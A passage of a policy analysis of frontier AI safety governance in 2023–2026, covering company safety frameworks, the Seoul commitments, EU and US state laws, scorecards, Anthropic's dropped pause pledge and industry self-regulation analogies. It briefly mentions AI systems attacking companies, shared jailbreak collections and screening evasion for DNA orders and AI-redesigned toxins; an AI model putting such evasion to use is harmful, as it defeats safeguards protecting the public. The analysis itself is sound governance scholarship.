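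Leicht recommended building government institutions with technical expertise first and waiting for clearer dangers before asking for binding rules. He accepted that his argument would be less persuasive if AI risks arrived suddenly. The break-ins of 2026 support parts of both positions. Campaigners can now show legislators real examples of AI systems attacking companies, but they also face opponents who gained experience in the early fights.

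### What reached governments

The extinction-risk statement had its clearest early effect in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the first AI safety summit a few days after the statement appeared, and he quoted it in a speech in October 2023, a week before he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. He had already been discussing the subject with AI executives when the statement appeared, so it may have done more to confirm his plan than to inspire it.

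The employees' letter of July 2026 probably influenced the wording of a political appeal that the employees had not been trying to influence. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes the appeal, in which 22 political leaders called for the control of frontier AI on 21 September. The employees had written that "to realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large" might need the option to buy time. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* gives, in Albanian, a sentence from the appeal that begins in almost the same way but ends with a call to act now.

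The leaders used the opportunity to call for international oversight of AI, but they did not repeat the employees' request. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, though they mention the Hugging Face attack in their text and ask for compulsory testing. The United States, the only government the employees had addressed, did not sign. According to Mesazhi, Washington and Beijing had both rejected calls to slow AI development for safety.

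## Frontier safety policies, from a nonprofit's proposal to law

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Developers could adopt this norm by themselves, whereas most of the appeals by scientists and campaigners asked governments to act. ARC Evals, a small American nonprofit, proposed such policies in September 2023. A little over two years later, twelve companies had published them, and the European Union, California and New York had adopted rules that call for them. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, removed that policy's best-known promise.

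### What a policy contains

Companies use different names for these documents. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most define capability thresholds, which are the abilities that would make a model need special precautions, and include tests for whether a model has reached them. They also list the safeguards against customer misuse and model theft that the company promises to have ready by then, and set out the conditions under which it will stop developing or deploying the model if those safeguards are not ready.

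ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR in late 2023, has written a sample policy that any company may copy. The policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), includes a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

To apply this clause, a company collects challenges and finds out how long experts take to solve them. Its testers then try to get the best performance from the model, because a careless test would understate the danger. Suppose they set 20 eight-hour challenges and the model solves 11. Its score of 55 per cent is above the threshold, so the company may not release the model until several safeguards are in place. It must check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking help, watch for criminal use, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter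 its inputs and outputs. The company could still serve unidentified customers by sending their hacking questions to a weaker model.

Before the company develops a model this capable, it must also have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model. The company therefore has to forecast what its next model will be able to do.

The example also shows why thresholds can be hard to apply. With 20 challenges, a score of 11 is compatible with a true success rate from about 34 to 74 per cent. A company eager to release the model could use this result to argue that it is probably below the threshold, while a cautious company could argue that it is probably above. METR's draft calls for safety margins to deal with this uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how large they should be.

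In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

### From one company to twelve

ARC Evals, which had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities, designed its proposal for people who disagreed about how dangerous AI would become. Those who expected a catastrophe would get a promise to stop, while those who thought such fears premature would give up little until a test found a dangerous ability. This let ARC Evals ask for something fairly precise without losing the sceptics' support.

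Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published the general proposal, and neither needed a government to do so. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would introduce similar policies and legislators would eventually draw on them. It also wanted to put pressure on its own staff by requiring them to finish certain safeguards before launching a model.

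Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. OpenAI did so in December 2023. Google DeepMind took eight months and published its policy on 17 May 2024, four days before a summit in Seoul where governments would ask companies for such policies. Google DeepMind's decision is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's that a norm can spread by example alone.

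British officials had taken up the idea a month after ARC Evals proposed it. In October 2023, before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, they asked leading developers to publish their safety practices and issued a guide to nine kinds of practice, with "responsible capability scaling" listed first.

On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea, the co-hosts of the Seoul summit, announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

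*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that kept the promise to publish. Three published before the Seoul summit opened and nine afterwards. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the last days before the Paris summit. This timing is the best evidence that the hosts made a difference, because companies just copying one another would probably have published at more scattered times.

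The hosts provided a deadline, a public list of names and a meeting where companies without a policy might be embarrassed. They also reached companies that felt less pressure from Anthropic's example, such as Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. A nonprofit would have had trouble getting sixteen companies to accept a deadline on the same day.

Neither host was a great power, but the United States signed the summit's declaration, and the Biden administration had already collected safety promises from many of the same companies. Middle powers therefore led at Seoul with a great power's approval, and their success is not evidence that they would have succeeded against American opposition.

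The hosts also could not make companies keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published a policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, are on neither of their lists. No government penalised the six, and the French hosts of the Paris summit focused mostly on investment and the public benefits of AI.

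### Chinese developers

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the commitments in Seoul, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. None of the three published a policy.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised safety teams and testing before release, but set no thresholds at which they would stop. The closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy came in July 2025 from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their framework has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

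The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published policy at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Its reviewers criticized these companies for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". A Chinese developer may reasonably expect Beijing to write the rules, and so see little use in writing its own first. If so, foreign campaigners will find it hard to spread this norm in China without official support. But Mistral, the leading French developer, has no published policy either, so Chinese politics can't be the whole explanation.

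### From promises to law

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025, which requires them to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies and civil society groups. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still satisfy the Act if they offer such models in Europe.

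California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Legislators had passed a stricter version in June, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law.

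GovAI and Anthropic agree that the voluntary policies gave legislators a foundation for these rules. Leading companies had already published such policies, so they could not easily call the requirement impractical. In California, nonprofits such as Encode sponsored the bill and Anthropic endorsed it.

| Date | Step | Who moved it | Part played by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy, then the general proposal | Anthropic and ARC Evals | None |
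| October 2023 | Guide to safety practices | British officials | A middle power asked companies to publish |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's policy | OpenAI | None was necessary |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's policy, then the Seoul commitments | Companies and the summit hosts | Britain and South Korea set a deadline |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Independent experts and the European Commission | The AI Act gives it legal weight |
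| September 2025 | SB 53 | State legislators, nonprofits and Anthropic | California made publication compulsory |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act | State legislators and campaigners | New York did the same from 2027 |

The first few companies therefore adopted safety policies without needing governments to push them. Government involvement was useful in getting the next nine to adopt them, and essential for companies that would never have volunteered. The EU and two American states passed binding rules, but the US federal government and China did not.

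By the first of the three tests, the norm of publishing a policy is established. Companies even give reasons for omissions. Cohere, for example, says it does not cover the risk of models that copy themselves because it considers research on the subject too immature. The practice has also spread well beyond its originators, to companies in at least four countries and into law on two continents, though some critical actors have not adopted it.

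The laws do much less to specify what a policy must contain. California lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company may weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less, because breaking a precise promise is easier to punish than breaking a vague one. Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation is still unclear.

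In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering its legal duties, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed the voluntary policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two, which suggests that the law required less than the company was then promising by choice.

### How the policies score

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tried to measure what the twelve policies commit companies to do. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. Two researchers first scored each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A company got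 less credit for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, because outsiders cannot measure terms like "severe". Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for saying how they would look for dangers that nobody had yet listed, and the other four scored 10 per cent.

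These scores rate written promises against a benchmark from industries with decades of experience, so 18 per cent is not a measure of how safe companies are compared with an airline. A company with good safety habits and a thin document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal just by adopting promises that somebody in the industry already makes. However, 24 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company that is years from building a dangerous model can easily promise to handle one well.

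The Future of Life Institute looks at companies' conduct as well as their documents. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators in six areas, and sent them a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew best. This was still the latest edition of its assessment in early December 2026.

| Company | Score for its policy, Stelling and colleagues | Grade for safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
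|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No policy | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No policy | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No policy | F | F |
| Mistral | No policy | F | F |

The two ratings use different methods but put the companies in nearly the same order, which is some reassurance. Neither rater is entirely neutral. SaferAI disclosed that it helped G42 write its policy, which came third with 24 per cent. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI rules, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed the superintelligence statement that the institute organised in October 2025. Both ratings also depend on what companies choose to disclose.

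A pledge backed by a great power fared only somewhat better. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models and protecting them from theft, and by July 2024 sixteen companies had signed. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined what the sixteen had publicly done to meet each commitment. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, but the average was just over 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

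A company that scored zero may protect its models well without disclosing how. Because the White House did not require companies to report on their progress, outsiders could not tell whether a company was neglecting protections or just not disclosing them. The percentages are not comparable with those for the safety policies because the researchers measured different things. But they do show that a great power's support did not guarantee compliance when companies faced neither a reporting requirement nor a penalty.

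### Whether scorecards change conduct

Stelling and colleagues expect public ratings to help because a company that cares about recruiting staff or dealing with regulators may want a better score, and because one company's strong promise is evidence against rivals who call the same promise impractical.

The longest series of scores comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities compile. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives an average of 37 points out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The rise in 2024 counts in favour of scorecards, because the researchers asked companies to submit information directly for that edition and some disclosed things they had not published before. The later fall is harder to interpret, because the researchers added new questions and new companies,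 including xAI, which scored only 14 points. Companies may have learned to answer the old questions without becoming more open in general.

In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a fuller safety framework. The institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so these laws may have influenced the updates more than the index did. xAI, by contrast, for the first time since the index began, did not return the institute's survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

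Scorecards seem to be effective at getting companies to disclose information and at making changes visible. There is much less evidence that a bad grade makes a company do something expensive. A grade would probably matter more if someone with power over the company used it, such as an insurer setting a premium or a regulator deciding which companies to investigate.

Leading companies with good grades also weakened their promises. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them. Google DeepMind's old policy described one threshold as AI research going about twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but the new one mentions only "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its policy and dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards.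 Neither company gave a clear reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned something or wanted more flexibility.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some policies allow a company to relax its safeguards if its competitors are less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Anthropic's older policy also allowed lower safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk.

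The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a company that withholds a similar model protects few people and loses customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

But each company's decision changes the standard for the next one. Suppose that all companies regard a 5 per cent increase in risk over the riskiest model on the market as marginal. After ten such releases, the risk they accept is about 63 per cent higher than at the start, although no company has taken a large step. Granovetter's reverse bandwagon works similarly, since each departure from a norm gives someone else a reason to abandon it.

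In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha (2026) sees some value in conditions like these because they let others know in advance how a company will react. But the announced reaction is to relax safeguards, which does nothing to limit the harm.

A condition can also work in the other direction, with a company promising to adopt a costly safeguard as soon as its rivals do. In a stag hunt, such promises could bring everyone to the safer outcome. Anthropic included both kinds of reasoning when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

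### Anthropic drops its pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause, whatever its rivals did, whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will follow the more demanding recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

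Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with the company's main argument, that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

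Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people.

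The political climate had also turned against regulation. No company could provide some of the safeguards needed at higher danger levels on its own. RAND researchers had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

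Company representatives emphasized competition more when they spoke to journalists. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that people had taken the pledge to be more binding than it was. The company had always been able to revise its policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

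One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute asked the company to reverse it. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

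OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months earlier, and Google DeepMind had loosened its policy five months earlier, so the charge that Anthropic undermined everyone else's policies is only partly fair. Anthropic also explained its change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. But the critics are right that the change harms others, because a developer that promises to stop whatever happens makes it safer for its rivals to stop too. Once every promise depends on what other developers do, somebody has to check what they are doing. The new policy requires Anthropic to be confident about its competitors, and it has no sure way to gain that confidence.

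The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports in some cases. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, although it does not treat the goals as firm commitments. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

### Gradual drift and joint planning

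Researchers have offered two broader explanations for why policies like these may fail. The first, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), borrows an idea from studies of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, but because each flight returned safely, managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. Eventually, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was dangerous.

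Barkett and colleagues find similar conditions at AI companies. Developers compete to release models quickly and treat an uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. Warnings from safety staff may not reach the people who decide. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, when Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

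Their comparison is a warning rather than a prediction, because they chose three famous disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, and such cases can't show how often organisations with the same habits avoid disaster. The idea also fits xAI better than Anthropic, which dropped its pledge openly, after a debate, rather than letting a practice slip unnoticed. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the report on test results that its own policy had led people to expect. A month later, it published a final policy that omitted the specific capability thresholds in its earlier draft. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

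Mengesha focuses more on what happens after prevention fails. Safety policies cover in detail when a company will release a model, but include little about how companies, governments and operators of power grids or hospitals would respond together to a serious accident. A company that prepares for such an accident bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits, so each company does too little.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know exactly how much they needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Similarly, Anthropic's biology tests were ambiguous, so it could not show rivals that a danger point had arrived and had little evidence with which to win their cooperation.

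Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. An organisation might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. Much like an expected fine, the bond would make the promise expensive to break. Some public authority would have to run the register, though it need not be American or Chinese. Companies would also have to take part, and they may not want to reveal plans that limit their freedom in a crisis.

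### What companies did when a threshold came

The third test is whether companies kept their policies when doing so was expensive. The best example that they did concerns biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for this risk, so it added filters and tightened security. METR notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that summer with ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. All three rivals chose caution when their results were uncertain, which is a success for the norm.

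The burden was moderate, though. Anthropic called it reasonable and released the model anyway. A company is also more likely to keep its rules if it can change them shortly before they apply. Eight days before Anthropic announced the safeguards, it revised its policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development before the promise faced such a test. The company was willing to make some sacrifices, and in the same period it gave up a Pentagon contract to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But stopping development would have risked more than a single contract, because the company might have lost its place at the frontier.

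The EU's Code of Practice still contains a weaker condition for stopping. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company still defines what is acceptable, but it must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, and it cannot remove the condition just by publishing a new version of its own policy.

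## Professional bodies, standards organisations and industry associations

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, so campaigners have reason to want the same promises in documents that no single company controls. Professional societies can put these promises in codes of conduct, standards organisations in technical standards, and industry associations in terms of membership. These bodies cannot pass laws, so they can bind people only by withholding something people need, such as a certificate, an insurance policy or access to a market. So far, they have little to withhold in frontier AI.

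### Codes of conduct

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) are the main professional societies for people who build AI. Under the ACM's code, last revised in 2018, members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing them or not deploy the system. Read strictly, this rule is more demanding than most frontier safety policies. Under the IEEE's code, engineers should put public safety first. Both societies can expel members who break their codes.

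In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, announced that it would withdraw certification from anyone who took part in an execution by lethal injection. Many hospitals require that certification, so a doctor who took part would have risked their career. The board could therefore enforce a norm that went against the policy of several state governments. An AI researcher expelled from a professional body, however, would probably keep their job, because AI companies do not require membership and no American state requires a licence to train a model.

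Software engineers have shown little interest in a comparable certificate. American licensing boards introduced an exam for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after about 80 people had taken it. The ACM had opposed licensing since 1999, arguing that knowledge in the field was too limited for a licence to guarantee safe software. The same objection applies to frontier AI, where experts still disagree about how to test a model.

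A code without penalties has to work by persuasion. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. The answers of participants told to consider the ACM code did not differ noticeably from the control group's. But the experiment measured only the effect of a brief reminder. Finnemore and Sikkink expected professions to spread norms through years of training, which could have more influence.

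### From proposal to standard

Technical standards apply to companies instead of individuals. The international organisations ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, so neither the American nor the Chinese body can veto a text.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the members voting must approve the project, and several must promise experts | About 3 months |
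| Drafting | A working group writes the text | Often a year or more |
| Committee | National bodies comment and negotiate until they reach consensus | 2 months or more per round |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft; two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve, and at most a quarter of all votes may be negative | About 3 months |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, unless the draft passed without technical changes | About 2 months |
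| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | Weeks |

ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. On that schedule, a committee that proposed a standard when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 would have published it in late 2025, when the models it had in mind were long out of date.

A published standard is voluntary until a buyer writes it into a contract or a regulator refers to it in a rule. World Trade Organization members must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard can enter many countries' laws without a separate campaign in each. California's SB 53 refers to standards more loosely, requiring large developers to describe how they approach incorporating international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, according to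 the legislative summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, and Anthropic was certified under it in January 2025. The standard requires a company to assess its risks, assign responsibility for them and correct failures. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so two certified companies could make opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

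European standards can have more legal force. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted for a law, regulators presume that it complies with the matching parts of that law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Their work concerns high-risk uses such as hiring, not frontier models. Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for frontier models in less than a year, because they did not need to win a series of national ballots.

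Standards committees can be as one-sided as companies that draft their own rules. Committee work is unpaid and slow, which favours people whose employers pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in early 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies.

### The Frontier Model Forum

An industry association can work faster than a standards committee because only its members have to agree. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to have a record of safety work and to provide evidence that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. In 2025 the Forum still had only these six members, which excluded xAI, Mistral, Cohere and every Chinese developer.

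The Forum's main product is written guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five technical reports through July 2026. One brief describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or safeguards. Another sorts the results of biological tests into those that companies should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private.

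The Forum's members, though rivals, also agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often a warning led a company to change anything. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership.

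This exchange is confidential, so it does little to hold companies to account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools, and warns that a system combining them might be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The distinction is sensible, but it means the Forum does not provide the incident register that 400 scientists asked for in October 2026.

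The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the Forum's operating revenue as $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member. The Forum now also manages a separate AI Safety Fund, partly financed by philanthropists, which has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One grant supported a 322-question test on practical virology problems, which developers and regulators can use to check whether a model might help someone do dangerous work.

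Employees of member companies hold all six seats on the Forum's board, and most of them work in policy or external affairs. The Forum's three mandates do not include inspecting members.

Industry bodies that ask for less restraint recruit far more widely. Less than a year after its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, had 305 members, including the Chinese company Ant Group. Companies gain directly when their agents can work with everyone else's, whereas a safety standard may require them to delay a product.

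### Nuclear plants, chemical works and DNA suppliers

American nuclear operators created the most successful of the older schemes. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a reactor joined. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies inspects each plant, and INPO then grades it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO's president presented the grades to the assembled chief executives. Each knew that an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them.

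A bad grade also costs an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Operators cannot go uninsured, because federal rules require about $1 billion of property insurance for a typical plant.

INPO also needed a regulator's backing. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then blamed the company's management, and senior executives left. Across the industry, annual emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one two decades later. The regulator had also tightened its rules, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

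AI companies would find peer inspection harder to accept than nuclear operators did. In 1979, those operators were mostly regional monopolies that could pass costs on to customers and had few secrets to protect from one another. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has proposed that AI laboratories test one another's models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, but with models that were already public. Testing before release would reveal a company's upcoming models to a rival.

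The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such pressure behind it. American chemical makers adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main association had to commit to codes on matters such as pollution and safety, but at first no outsider checked whether they complied, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

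King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 plants, owned by some 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and type of business. Companies that joined had been dirtier than average, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can use membership to look responsible without changing much.

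Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and still found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But in a separate study, they estimated that the programme had cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. An accident destroys a company's own equipment and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, an association may do more to prevent embarrassing break-ins than to reduce risks that fall mainly on the public.

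Companies that make DNA to order give a more encouraging example. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members check each order against a database of dangerous organisms, verify the customer's identity, and refuse orders they cannot justify. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. They took on the expense of screening before any country required it, though the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

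The remaining 20 per cent matters because someone who wants to make a pathogen needs only one careless supplier. Members also screened only sequences of at least 200 letters at first, and laboratories can now buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves. In a test published in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 sent them. The consortium objected that the fragments were legal and the customer legitimate. The point about the customer is fair, but the objection does not explain why the disguises worked.

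The industry has been better at repairing faults that everyone wants to fix. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers had warned suppliers privately, and several had installed a patch before the results came out. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks could work the same way.

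### What could give a private standard force

Insurers could do for AI what they did for nuclear power if developers needed insurance and insurers could estimate the likely losses. But no law requires frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe, and insurers have little data. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard American policy wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers that use these clauses have no reason to inspect for the risks they exclude. Even an insurer that covers AI has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit, so if a policy pays at most $300 million, the insurer gains nothing by preventing the next $10 billion of damage.

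Companies have sometimes enforced a standard without a regulator. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks jointly wrote security rules for handling card numbers, and shops that break them can face fines or lose the ability to take cards. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to sell models that lack an agreed certificate. But the three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have invested in frontier developers or build models themselves, so refusing would often hurt their own business.

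Ordinary customers have less power than card networks but fewer conflicts of interest. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. A bank or hospital system could refuse to buy a model without one, though it would need expert help to judge the argument.

Investors gained more influence over Anthropic when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. TLT (2026), a British law firm, notes that the company had given investors an unusually stark warning about the risks of advanced AI. Shareholders of an American public company can sue over misleading statements, so Anthropic now runs a greater legal risk if it abandons a safety practice while still advertising it. But they can't sue merely because a company announces that it will take more risks.

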